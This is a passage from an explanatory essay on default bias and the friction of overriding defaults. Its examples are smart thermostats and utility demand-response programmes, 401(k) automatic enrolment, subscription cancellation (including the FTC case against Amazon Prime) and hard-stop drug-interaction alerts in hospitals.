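This rules out only the most extreme kind of default bias. Suppose a woman finds overriding as unpleasant as two degrees of extra warmth. She will override when her house is three degrees too warm and put up with one degree on all the other afternoons, even though she would refuse that degree if overriding took no effort. Her thermostat's log would contain occasional overrides, each after a climb in the wedge, much like the Ontario logs. Occasional overrides therefore show roughly how uncomfortable people have to be before they act, but not that they are content the rest of the time.

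Overrides would also be rare if they took a lot of effort, so their rarity is weak evidence for Blonz and colleagues' view that avoiding discomfort takes people little effort. The small wedges are better evidence that most people had little to correct. The exception is the third of households that were usually at home, where people may have been tolerating half a degree or more that they didn't want.

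The strength scale is a better test of default bias because a single change to it lasts. By January 2020, 318 of the 1,151 Eco+ households with data had a different setting from the one they started with, and 45% of those had made it stronger. If the default had been too strong for most people, nearly all the changes should have been to a weaker setting. Another 100 households had switched the feature off during setup by choosing the lowest strength, and 76 did so later.

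On the other hand, 72% kept their initial strength and the average stayed just below the default of 4, which inertia would also produce. Only about a third of the Eco+ households in the experiment had the price feature running, so many may have had nothing to react to. The rest had about two months to find out whether they liked it before air conditioning stopped in October. If Ecobee had started a random half of the households at a strength of 2, the difference between the halves would have shown how much of the agreement with the default reflected preference rather than inertia.

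### When a utility turns up the temperature

Utility programmes are more demanding for customers than Eco+ was. Xcel Energy runs AC Rewards, a demand response programme in Colorado. The consultancy Guidehouse evaluated its 2020 season in a report included in Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022). That summer, Xcel raised customers' cooling settings by 4 °F (about 2 °C) on 15 weekday afternoons, for four or six hours at a time. Customers could opt out of any event by changing the temperature themselves.

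Guidehouse surveyed customers after three of the events. Of the 220 people who answered, 44% knew that an event had taken place, and 44% of those said they had opted out. That is about 20% of all respondents, assuming nobody opted out without knowing about the event. This rate is well below the figure of up to 30% that Pathak and colleagues cite for direct control by utilities, but far above the 5% for ordinary afternoons in Ontario. The larger temperature change may be one reason.

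Most of those who opted out noticed the event because the house got warmer, rather than through a notification. Better notifications would probably lead to more overrides, but perhaps not many more, since many of the people who noticed nothing may have been out or comfortable. The survey answers aren't entirely reliable, because 13 of the 83 customers Guidehouse surveyed on a day without an event said there had been one.

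Unhappy customers complained that the events lasted too long and came at the hottest time of day, when people were also preparing meals. Repetition seems to have increased dissatisfaction, as it may have in the Delaware dormitories. On 13 August, the day after a six-hour event, customers' average satisfaction with the event's length was 4.6 out of 10, compared with 6.0 and 6.4 after the two other events in the survey. Only 25 people gave ratings that day, but the difference was statistically significant.

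Some customers in Guidehouse's focus groups had Ecobee's Eco+ as well as Xcel's AC Rewards, and couldn't tell which had changed the temperature. They could still turn it back down for the afternoon. But someone who wanted to stop the changes for good would have to work out whether to leave AC Rewards or change the Eco+ settings, and might easily make the wrong choice. Another utility told Guidehouse that customers who also used a manufacturer's energy-saving programme left the utility's programme at a higher rate.

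### Colorado, 30 August 2022

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32 °C), an unexpected outage in Pueblo reduced the power supply while air conditioners were running hard. Xcel declared an "energy emergency" and locked the thermostats of about 22,000 AC Rewards customers for several hours. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, it was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override Xcel's settings.

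Customers received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year after that. The rules allowed them to opt out of events at any time, except in rare system emergencies, as Boston 25 News (2022) reported.

Tony Talarico found out about the exception when he tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada. The thermostat displayed a message that the temperature was locked, and the temperature stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). He told Denver7 that they could normally override such messages, and that he'd had no idea Xcel could lock the thermostat. To him, an emergency meant a danger to life, such as a massive wildfire. On social media, other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 °F (31 °C). Some said they felt dumb for signing up, according to the Minnesota radio station KNSI (2022).

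Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, replied that the programme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control in return for the payments. He acknowledged that the event was uncomfortable, but said that it was short and helped everybody. The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022) quotes Michelle Aguayo, an Xcel spokeswoman, as saying that customers know about the lock when they enrol and can leave the programme if it no longer suits them.

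Customers had accepted the terms, but many may not have known what they said. When Guidehouse surveyed a few dozen new customers in 2020, more than half expected events to raise their setting by only two or three degrees, and 40% expected a warning by email. Xcel had stopped sending those emails, although its website still listed them as an option. Customers who misunderstood events that happened 15 times a summer were unlikely to know that Xcel could lock their thermostats, which it had never done. They had also been able to override every event for six years, which would have led them to expect that they always could. Guidehouse had found that reluctance to give up control kept people from joining, and had advised Xcel to promote customers' control of their devices in its marketing.

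Being able to leave the programme is a weak substitute for being able to override the thermostat. Leaving protects a customer from the next lock, but it is little help in a house that is already at 88 °F unless Xcel releases the thermostat at once. The lock stopped customers from changing the temperature, which Blonz and colleagues rank as the easiest way to deal with an overheated house. They rank going somewhere else as the hardest.

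The 2020 survey gives a rough idea of what the lock achieved, though not of whether an emergency justifies it. If a fifth of the 22,000 customers would otherwise have opted out, the lock kept about 4,400 households in the event and did not change the electricity use of the other 17,600. The number who would have opted out was probably higher, since people override more on hot days. Ordinary events let the people who suffer most drop out, so the extra savings from a lock come entirely from people who would have dropped out, including those in the hottest houses.

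It is unclear how many customers left the programme after the lock. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports more than 6,300 new AC Rewards participants in the first nine months of the year, but gives no number for departures, and eight of those months came before the lock.

Xcel may since have changed its rules. As of August 2026, it still offers Colorado customers $100 for joining its programme and $25 a year, and promises on the enrolment page that they can "opt out of any event, any time". The page doesn't mention emergencies, but the exception for them may remain in the full terms. If it does, a customer who joined because of that promise would have a stronger complaint than Talarico's if Xcel locked their thermostat.

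## Opting out of retirement saving and subscriptions

Staying out of a retirement plan is easier to put a price on than half a degree of unwanted warmth. Many US employers add money to whatever an employee saves, so an employee who stays out gives up a known sum. Economists have used such sums to estimate override friction at about $250 to $2,000. Similar methods show how much companies earn from customers who would rather not be subscribed.

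### Enrolled unless you object

A 401(k) is a US retirement plan that employees pay into from their salaries. Traditionally, they had to sign up. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studies a large company that switched to automatic enrollment for new employees in April 1998. Unless they chose otherwise, the company enrolled them and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund. Employees hired in the previous year still had to sign up, so Madrian and Shea could compare the two groups.

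By mid-1999, 86% of the later group were saving, compared with 49% of the earlier group, who had worked there longer. When Madrian and Shea compared the groups after similar lengths of service, the gap was 48 percentage points, a figure Choi, Laibson and colleagues also cite. Other employers have had similar results. The working-paper version of a study discussed below reviews earlier research and finds that automatic enrolment raises participation by 26 to 91 percentage points.

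By many employees' own account, not saving was a misaligned default. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* describes a 2001 survey at a large employer in which 68% of employees felt they were saving too little. Although 24% planned to start saving more soon, only 3% did.

Automatic enrolment got non-savers to save, but it also led some people to save less than they would have if they had signed up themselves. About three quarters of the automatically enrolled savers in Madrian and Shea's study contributed exactly the default rate of 3%, which few earlier employees had picked.

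### Turning a forgone gain into a price

Suppose a woman earns $38,000 a year and her employer adds 50 cents to every dollar she saves, up to 6% of her pay. If she saves 6%, the employer adds $1,140 a year. If she knows this, wants the money and still doesn't sign up, then signing up must seem to her to cost at least $1,140. If a colleague in the same position does sign up, it must cost him less than he gains. An economist with records of many employees who have different amounts at stake can look for the cost that best reproduces how many of them stay at the default.

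The economist Stefano DellaVigna made the simple version of this calculation in 2009 and concluded that opting out must cost more than $1,000. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) lets the cost differ between people and estimates an average of about $2,000, with no cost for 40% of employees and about $3,200 for the rest. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) uses data from more than 100 US plans and estimates the cost at only about $250.

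Even $250 would be a lot for filling in a form alone, but Choukhmane's estimate also covers the effort of paying attention to the plan, seeking advice and working out how much to save. It measures in dollars whatever keeps people at the default, and paperwork may be a small part of that.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The higher estimates treat the employer's money as lost if an employee doesn't claim it now. In Choukhmane's model, she can make up for it later. Suppose the woman on $38,000 wants to save an average of 3% of her pay over two years. If she saves 3% each year, her employer adds $570 a year, or $1,140 in total. If she saves nothing in the first year and 6% in the second, her employer still adds $1,140. If we counted only the first year, she would appear to have lost $570, and we would have to assume a large opt-out cost to explain why she saved nothing.

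The employer's money is also worth less to her than its face value, because she would lose part of it if she left the company soon. According to Choukhmane's online appendix, employees in the plans he used for his estimate could keep on average only 44% of it if they left right away, and 73% after two years. She would also usually pay a tax penalty to withdraw her savings before retirement. Since she gains less by signing up today, a smaller cost is enough to explain why she doesn't.

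Choukhmane's 2019 draft tests how much these assumptions matter by changing them one at a time and re-estimating the cost, using only employees' first year in the job.

| Assumption | Estimated opt-out cost |
| --- | --- |
| Choukhmane's own model | $226 |
| Employees can choose a contribution rate only when they start a job | $752 |
| Employees can withdraw savings without penalty while unemployed | $607 |
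| Employees face no uncertainty about their income | $322 |

The estimate more than triples if the economist assumes employees have no chance to catch up, although their behaviour is the same in every row. An opt-out cost in dollars therefore depends heavily on how much the economist assumes people would gain by opting out.

Choukhmane's assumptions seem closer to how these plans work, and his model does well on data he did not use to build it. Those data come from 86 other plans in which employers had raised a default contribution rate that was already above zero. In the 2019 draft, the model's predictions were statistically indistinguishable from what employees did for eight of the 11 kinds of increase considered, such as from 3% to 6%. Still, the model fails a formal test of fit to the original data, and it assumes that opting out costs everyone the same at all times.

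That last assumption is hard to reconcile with the Medicare drug plans, where many people chose actively on one occasion and not on another. If employees' attention varies in the same way, $250 may describe hardly anyone. It could come from combining people who had forgotten about the plan with people who needed ten minutes to change it. The figure is useful for predicting how many employees will leave a given default, but an employer can't tell from it whether a simpler form would help.

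*What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?* (Choukhmane and de Silva, 2024) later estimated that a different choice, changing how a retirement account is invested, costs people a similar amount, about $160.

### Who stays at a bad default

A flat cost of $250 is more likely to keep low earners at the default than high earners, because low earners have less money at stake. Undersaving by 1% of pay amounts to $250 a year on a $25,000 salary and $1,000 on a $100,000 salary. In Choukhmane's 2019 draft, the lowest-paid participants were 40 percentage points more likely than the highest-paid to stay at the default rate. A model in which the cost rose in proportion to earnings could not reproduce this difference.

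One employer enrolled its staff in a retirement plan at 12% of pay, which was probably the wrong rate for nearly all of them, because the employer matched only contributions above 12%. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* reports that 25% of employees had still not opted out after a year, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Those who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than would be expected of employees who chose a similar rate, so the people least able to afford the contribution were the most likely to keep making it. The study suggests that low earners may face higher psychological barriers to making an active decision.

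Low earners might also stay at an ordinary default because it suits them. *Who Is Easier to Nudge?* (2016) separates the two possibilities by looking at when people leave. It assumes that an employee who dislikes the default faces a new opt-out cost each period and leaves the first time that cost is low enough. Few members of a group that mostly likes the default will ever leave, while members of a group that dislikes it but finds leaving hard will keep leaving month after month. The two groups can look the same in a single count of people still at the default, but a two-year record can distinguish them.

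### Three explanations for staying

People could stay with a default because leaving it takes effort, because they mean to leave but keep putting it off, or because they take it as advice. The default could also change what they want, by making any other contribution rate feel like a loss or by anchoring their idea of a normal rate.

Choukhmane tests some of these ideas by looking at what happens when an employer raises a default that is already above zero. An employee who would like to save 1% of her pay may not bother to change a 3% default. A 6% default is far enough from what she wants to be worth changing, and she then goes all the way down to 1%. If opting out takes effort, a higher default should therefore lower some people's saving. If the default works as an anchor, or if saving up to the default rate doesn't feel like a loss of pay, a higher default should raise some people's saving,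 and fewer people should end up at the lowest rates.

In 101 plans that raised their defaults, participation fell by 0.5 percentage points after a one-point increase and by 2.9 points after a four-point increase. More people also chose a contribution rate above zero but below the old default. These results support the explanation that people keep defaults because changing them takes effort. They also resemble the result from the OECD offices, where a two-degree cut in the default lowered the chosen temperature by less than a one-degree cut did. But the effects are small, so they show only how the few employees whose choices changed behave. Some of the many who stayed may well have taken the default as advice.

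*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports a randomised experiment with employees of a large company in Afghanistan. The company randomly chose which employees to enrol in a savings account by default and which to leave to sign up themselves. It also randomly offered some of them matching contributions. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% match did. The researchers could observe which payment had the same effect as the default, which is a more direct way to price it than inferring a cost from a model.

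Further interventions encouraged employees to abandon the default, and the researchers separately measured how strongly each person favoured the present over the future. They attribute the default's effect largely to this "present bias" and to the mental effort of comparing savings plans. Neither explanation has much to do with how long it takes to submit a change. Choukhmane notes that the experiment did not directly test anchoring or loss aversion.

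Whether people see a default as advice may matter more in other settings. In the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, default effects were larger in studies where the default looked like a recommendation. But those studies also differed in many other ways, whereas Blumenstock and colleagues randomised people within one company.

### How procrastination inflates the price

Suppose changing a savings plan takes $50 worth of effort, and every month of delay costs an employee $20. Someone who weighs the present and the future equally makes the change immediately, because waiting a month would add $20 to the total cost. A present-biased employee counts anything in the future at half its value. Changing the plan today would cost her $50, while changing it next month would cost $70 in all, which feels like $35 today, so she waits. Next month she faces the same choice and waits again.

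After a year she has lost $240 by putting off a task that takes $50 worth of effort. An economist who assumed that she weighed the future properly would conclude that the task must have cost her at least $240. Inferred opt-out costs can therefore be far above the actual effort. The difference matters to a designer because leaving her alone is good for her if opting out really costs $240, but she would be better off with a deadline if it costs $50 and she keeps putting it off.

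### When to make everybody choose

An employer can avoid setting a default by requiring each new employee to state a choice. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a company that had required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to save. The company later dropped the requirement and left employees to sign up by telephone. Three months after joining, 69% of employees were saving under the compulsory form, compared with 41% under the telephone system. The telephone system took about 30 months to reach the savings pattern that the form had produced in three.

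Carroll and colleagues then worked out that a compulsory choice is better than any default when people want very different things and also tend to procrastinate. The example above shows why both conditions matter. Suppose 100 employees join a company where making a choice takes $50 worth of effort. A compulsory choice costs them $5,000 in total, however well a default would have suited them.

| Employees whom the default doesn't suit | Total cost of a default if they opt out at once | Total cost of a default if they wait a year | Total cost of a compulsory choice |
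| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $500 | $2,900 | $5,000 |
| 50 | $2,500 | $14,500 | $5,000 |

If nobody procrastinates, the default is always at least as good as a compulsory choice, because only the people it doesn't suit have to spend any effort. If those people wait a year, each loses $290 ($240 from the delay and $50 of effort), and the compulsory choice is cheaper once the default is wrong for 18 or more of the 100. The example assumes that people choose well when forced to. New employees who know little about pensions may not, which favours a sensible default.

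The model of Carroll and colleagues also implies that when people procrastinate, a default that suits hardly anyone can be better than a moderately bad one, because it gets them to act. Thaler and Sunstein had earlier proposed choosing the default that the fewest people would opt out of. But a mediocre default may have few opt-outs only because people don't dislike it enough to change it. The 12% plan was an unintended test of the opposite approach. It got more people to opt out, but harmed the low earners who stayed.

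### Publication bias and the size of default effects

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find large effects, so an average of published studies can overstate the true effect. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 publications on nudges of all kinds, including defaults, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is moderately large. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed the same data with a correction for missing studies, and the average fell to 0.04. It also reported that effects varied widely, so some nudges could still work.

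DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem by obtaining all the trials, published or not, run by two large "nudge units" that work with US governments. The trials raised the behaviour they targeted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of the gap.

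Both results are good reasons to distrust the average published nudge. They are much weaker evidence against defaults, because most of the nudges were things like reminders and reworded letters, and the nudge units had hardly ever changed a default. The average effect of 27 percentage points that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for defaults may be somewhat inflated. But payroll records from many companies show participation jumping when employers start enrolling people automatically, and it would take a very large number of unpublished failures to cancel that out.

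### What remains after a few years

The doubts about automatic saving are about how long its effects last. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine companies that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after each change with about 56,000 hired in the year before.

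Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies had in effect done, suggested that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income on average. Following employees for longer and counting only money that stayed in the accounts lowered the estimate to 0.6%. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6% of income, and automatic increases on top of it added 0.2%.

One reason is that employees who had to sign up themselves gradually did so, and raised their contributions faster than those who were enrolled automatically. People also change jobs often. When they leave, they may lose some of their employer's contributions, and they cash out 42% of the money in their accounts.

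Employees also rejected the automatic increases more often than economists had believed. An earlier study had estimated acceptance at about 85%, mostly by counting people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues instead checked whether contributions rose, and found that in 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. In plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, acceptance stayed at 60% or more. Choi and colleagues suggest that the dates of the increases may have been more noticeable in the 21 plans than in Vanguard's.

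The plans also differ in how they treat an override. In plans run by two other administrators, Voya and Empower, the yearly increases stop as soon as an employee changes her contribution rate. Vanguard asks her whether she wants them to continue, with her previous answer already selected. An employee who only wants to save 1% less this year may therefore end the increases for good or keep them, depending on the administrator, without thinking about it.

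Choukhmane likewise finds that the gains from automatic enrolment shrink considerably after three years. He also followed people in the UK who moved from an employer that enrolled them automatically to one that didn't. They were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's plan than other new employees. Some may have been waiting for the new employer to enrol them, since the law would soon require it to. In Afghanistan, by contrast, Blumenstock and colleagues found that employees their company had enrolled by default were more likely to keep saving after the experiment ended.

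The friction of signing up seems to delay saving for many people rather than prevent it. Under the old default, people saved nothing unless they acted. Its correction rate is very low after three months and much higher after three years, so the rate means little without a time limit. The delay can be long-lasting for the lowest earners. In Choukhmane's 2019 draft, a model of whole working lives predicts that automatic enrolment at 3% would raise wealth at 65 by more than 12% for the bottom tenth of earners and change it by less than 2% for the top 70%.

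### When a subscription stops renewing itself

Subscription sellers benefit from the same inertia. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines a negative option as a sales term that treats a customer's silence as consent to be charged. For example, a streaming service that renews every month keeps charging a customer until she cancels, even if she has stopped watching.

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses payment card replacements to study what happens when customers must act to keep a subscription. When a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the subscription service can no longer charge the old one, so the customer has to enter a new card or let the subscription lapse. The timing of the replacement has little to do with how much she likes the service, which makes it close to a random test.

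Einav and colleagues used records from a large card network to study ten popular services. About 2% of subscribers cancelled in an ordinary month, compared with at least 8% in a month when their card changed.

These two rates give a rough estimate of how long people pay for a subscription they don't want. Suppose 8% of subscribers want to leave at any given time and 2% cancel each month. A quarter of the people who want to leave then do so each month, so the average unwanted subscription lasts about four months and, at $15 a month, costs $60 a person.

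If the extra cancellations came from people who were about to leave anyway, unusually few would cancel in the following months. NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* reports that among customers whose cards changed after a year, the share still subscribed dropped sharply and then kept falling at the same pace as before. The new card therefore seems to have led people to cancel who would otherwise have kept paying for a long time. But entering a new card number also takes effort, and some people who liked the service may have let it lapse for that reason. That would make the friction of cancelling look larger than it is.

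Einav and colleagues estimate that this friction roughly doubles what sellers earn from a given group of subscribers. They base the estimate on two simple models, one in which people forget about their subscriptions and one in which cancelling takes effort. Strulov-Shlain points out in *Discussion*, a set of slides on the paper, that the right policy depends on why people don't cancel. A better cancel button will help if cancelling is a chore, but people who have forgotten that they are paying will never see it. A reminder, or a renewal date on which they have to say yes, would do more for them.

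### Six clicks to leave Amazon Prime

Companies can also obstruct customers who remember to cancel. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, alleging that it signed people up to Prime without their consent and made it hard to leave. According to the complaint, customers could join with one or two clicks, but to cancel online they had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, several of which led away from cancelling. Amazon's internal name for the process was "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The company simplified the process in April 2023, two months before the lawsuit.

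Six clicks take a minute or two, which is worth far less than the $250 that economists infer for savings plans, but they seem to have reduced cancellations. Business Insider reported in 2022 that, according to internal documents, Prime cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017 after Amazon introduced the process. The people it stopped had already noticed the subscription, decided to leave and found the right page. Each further page gave them a reason to stay and another chance to give up or to believe, wrongly, that they had finished. Counting clicks doesn't capture this, because a click on "continue to cancel" is much easier than one that requires working out which of five buttons cancels.

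Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement includes a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion set aside for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon must also offer a clear button for declining Prime and a way to cancel that is no harder than signing up.

Customers who had joined through certain pages and hardly used Prime automatically received refunds of up to $51. Other customers got no refund by default and had to submit a claim. Many people who don't get around to cancelling a subscription probably don't get around to claiming a refund either.

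### Where cancellation law stands

The FTC's 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule would have required companies to make ending a subscription no more difficult than starting one and to get a customer's clear agreement to recurring charges. In July 2025, days before the main requirements were due to take effect, a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires. The court did not decide whether the rule was a good idea.

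Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that the decision brought back a much narrower rule from 1973. That rule covers only plans like the old book clubs, in which the seller announces each shipment in advance and sends it unless the customer declines. In March 2026 the FTC started over by requesting public comments. It offered no draft rule and asked whether a new one was needed, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026).

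In the meantime, the FTC still brings cases under its general power against unfair and deceptive practices and under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). The act requires a simple way to stop recurring charges and was the basis of the case against Amazon. But "simple" is vague, so the FTC has to argue about each company's cancellation process separately. Some local governments have gone further, including New York City, which adopted its own click-to-cancel rules in July 2026, as Bode (2026) reported in *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On*.

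Consumers in the European Union can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required businesses that sell through a website or app to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function throughout that period. The customer fills in a few details and confirms, and the business must acknowledge the withdrawal. People no longer have to find the right email address or write a letter.

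The withdrawal function helps someone who regrets a subscription in the first two weeks, but not a customer who forgets about one and notices the charges a year later, because the right to withdraw has expired by then. Some countries have their own rules for that case. Since July 2022, for example, Germany has required a cancellation button for most ongoing contracts that consumers can sign up for online, though customers still have to notice that they are paying.

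## Drug-safety alerts that doctors can or cannot dismiss

In a hospital, making an automated decision harder to override can protect a patient. Many hospital doctors order drugs through software that checks each order and shows an alert if, for example, the new drug interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes.

When an alert blocks an order, the patient by default doesn't get the drug. The doctor, who decides on the patient's behalf within the hospital's rules, can override this default by going ahead with the order. The default is misaligned if she would still give the drug after understanding the danger, and friction then delays treatment. If she would instead cancel the order, the default is sound and friction protects the patient. Making overrides easier therefore helps some patients and harms others.

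### Clicking past an alert or calling the pharmacy

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* quotes definitions from a Yale review of 32 articles on hard stops. A passive alert displays information and requires no response. A soft stop lets the doctor proceed after entering a reason. A hard stop either prevents the order or requires a third party to release it.

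Many soft stops take even less effort. They usually require the doctor only to acknowledge the alert, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, whereas getting past a hard stop may mean consulting a pharmacist or a specialist. Acknowledging an alert takes seconds, but a consultation takes a phone call and any wait to reach somebody. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's medical centre, describes an intermediate "nearly hard stop", which blocks the order unless the doctor certifies by a "deliberately inconvenient method" that the patient needs it.

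### The warfarin trial

Patients who take warfarin to prevent blood clots are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Penn researchers Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010) tested a nearly hard-stop alert for this combination in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly all of them resident doctors, to the new alert or to ordinary practice.

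To get past the new alert, a doctor had to telephone the pharmacist, whereas in ordinary practice the pharmacist telephoned the doctor to warn of the risk. The trial therefore changed who had to act as well as how much effort an override took. Doctors could also get past the alert by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia, but they did so only seven times, according to *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011).

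The "desired response" was to refrain from reordering the drug within ten minutes. It followed 57% of alerts in the group with the nearly hard stop, compared with 13.5% of the occasions that would have triggered the alert in the control group.

A companion trial tested a much smaller increase in friction. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to receive either a passive alert or one they had to answer. The alerts warned against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen.

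| What the doctor faced | Drug combined with warfarin | Desired responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive alert | Anti-inflammatory painkiller | 154 of 560 (28%) |
| Alert requiring a response | Anti-inflammatory painkiller | 114 of 464 (25%) |
| Call from a pharmacist | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 20 of 148 (13.5%) |
| Nearly hard stop | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 111 of 194 (57%) |

Requiring a phone call made a large difference, but requiring a response made no detectable difference. Only rows about the same drug are directly comparable, however. Doctors heeded a passive message about painkillers more often than a pharmacist's call about the antibiotic, so they probably found the antibiotic harder to do without. The companion trial's estimate is also very uncertain, and is compatible with the required response either cutting the odds of an inappropriate order by about 30% or doubling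 them.

### Four delayed treatments

The nearly hard stop also kept drugs from patients who needed them. Strom and Schinnar report that one patient got the antibiotic three days late, and that a critically ill patient who needed it to prevent infection did not get it. Two others waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial after about six of its planned seven months. Before the trial, the same board had questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group an alert that seemed certain to work.

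The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. It made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic and directed their doctors to the pharmacy. For a patient already on the antibiotic who needed warfarin, the only instruction was to stop the antibiotic. If that patient needed both drugs, the doctor would have had to guess that the pharmacy could help.

Four of the 52 patients in that group who had triggered an alert, or about one in 13, had a treatment delayed or missed. Their medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Nobody checked how many bleeds the alert had prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

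The 57% figure counts every order that a doctor dropped for ten minutes, whether or not the patient needed the drug, so it also doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. A doctor who reached the pharmacy 15 minutes later could count as having heeded the alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* uses a 48-hour window instead, because many doctors who had apparently accepted an alert later prescribed the same drug again.

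The effect also weakened over time. The share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. Doctors may have learned to get past the alert quickly or stopped taking it seriously. Only 55 clinicians in the alert group triggered it, so a few people's habits could explain much of the decline.

After the trial, the hospitals went back to calls from pharmacists. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, which is sometimes the right treatment, for instance for people with HIV. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, Strom said hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, for orders that are never acceptable. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A hard stop on that order can't delay appropriate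 treatment.

### How doctors get around hard stops

Four studies in the Yale review compared hard stops with soft ones. Three found that hard stops worked better, and the fourth, on renewing orders to restrain patients, found no difference. None compared how often patients were harmed, so the Philadelphia trial is unusual in having recorded delays.

Doctors can also get past a hard stop without openly overriding it. In one study that TechTarget describes, a template for clinical notes required doctors to state the purpose of chemotherapy, and some stopped using the template. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold for an alert. A compulsory pain assessment led many doctors to take the fastest route through the form, even if the resulting record contradicted itself.

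The software would log none of these as overrides, so a hospital might conclude that doctors had accepted the rule when the rule had made the patients' records less reliable. Doctors accepted hard stops more readily in hospitals that involved them in the design and responded quickly to complaints, and one study attributed doctors' acceptance to the rarity of its alerts. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), a medication-safety bulletin, also recommends involving doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops.

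### What an override rate of 90% means

Doctors override most ordinary alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found an average override rate of 80%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. These rates alone don't show whether doctors are ignoring good advice. In the made-up hospitals below, doctors override 90 of every 100 alerts for three different reasons.

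| | Poor alerts, careful doctors | Poor alerts, careless doctors | Good alerts, careless doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts that are wrong | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong alerts that doctors override | 90 | 81 | 18 |
| Alerts that are right | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Right alerts that doctors override | 0 | 9 | 72 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that are appropriate | 100% | 90% | 20% |

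The first hospital needs better alerts, while the third needs its doctors to pay more attention, or perhaps a hard stop. Making alerts harder to dismiss in the first hospital would only waste time and delay treatment.

To tell such cases apart, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review a sample of overrides against the patients' charts and published guidelines. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies on overrides and their appropriateness. One of them, on outpatients, includes results similar to those in the table. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones.

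Even doctors who override many alerts may usually be right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates for drug-interaction alerts. About 68% of the overrides were appropriate. Most of the others were worrying because the drug combinations put patients at risk of problems such as sharp falls in blood pressure or heart damage.

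### Why judging the overrides is not enough

The middle column of the table shows a weakness of these reviews. The doctors in it dismiss nine alerts in ten without thinking, but 90% of their overrides are appropriate because most of the alerts are wrong. Their correction rate is also 90%. A hospital could easily conclude from these figures that its doctors were using good judgement, even though they had overridden nine of the ten alerts that mattered.

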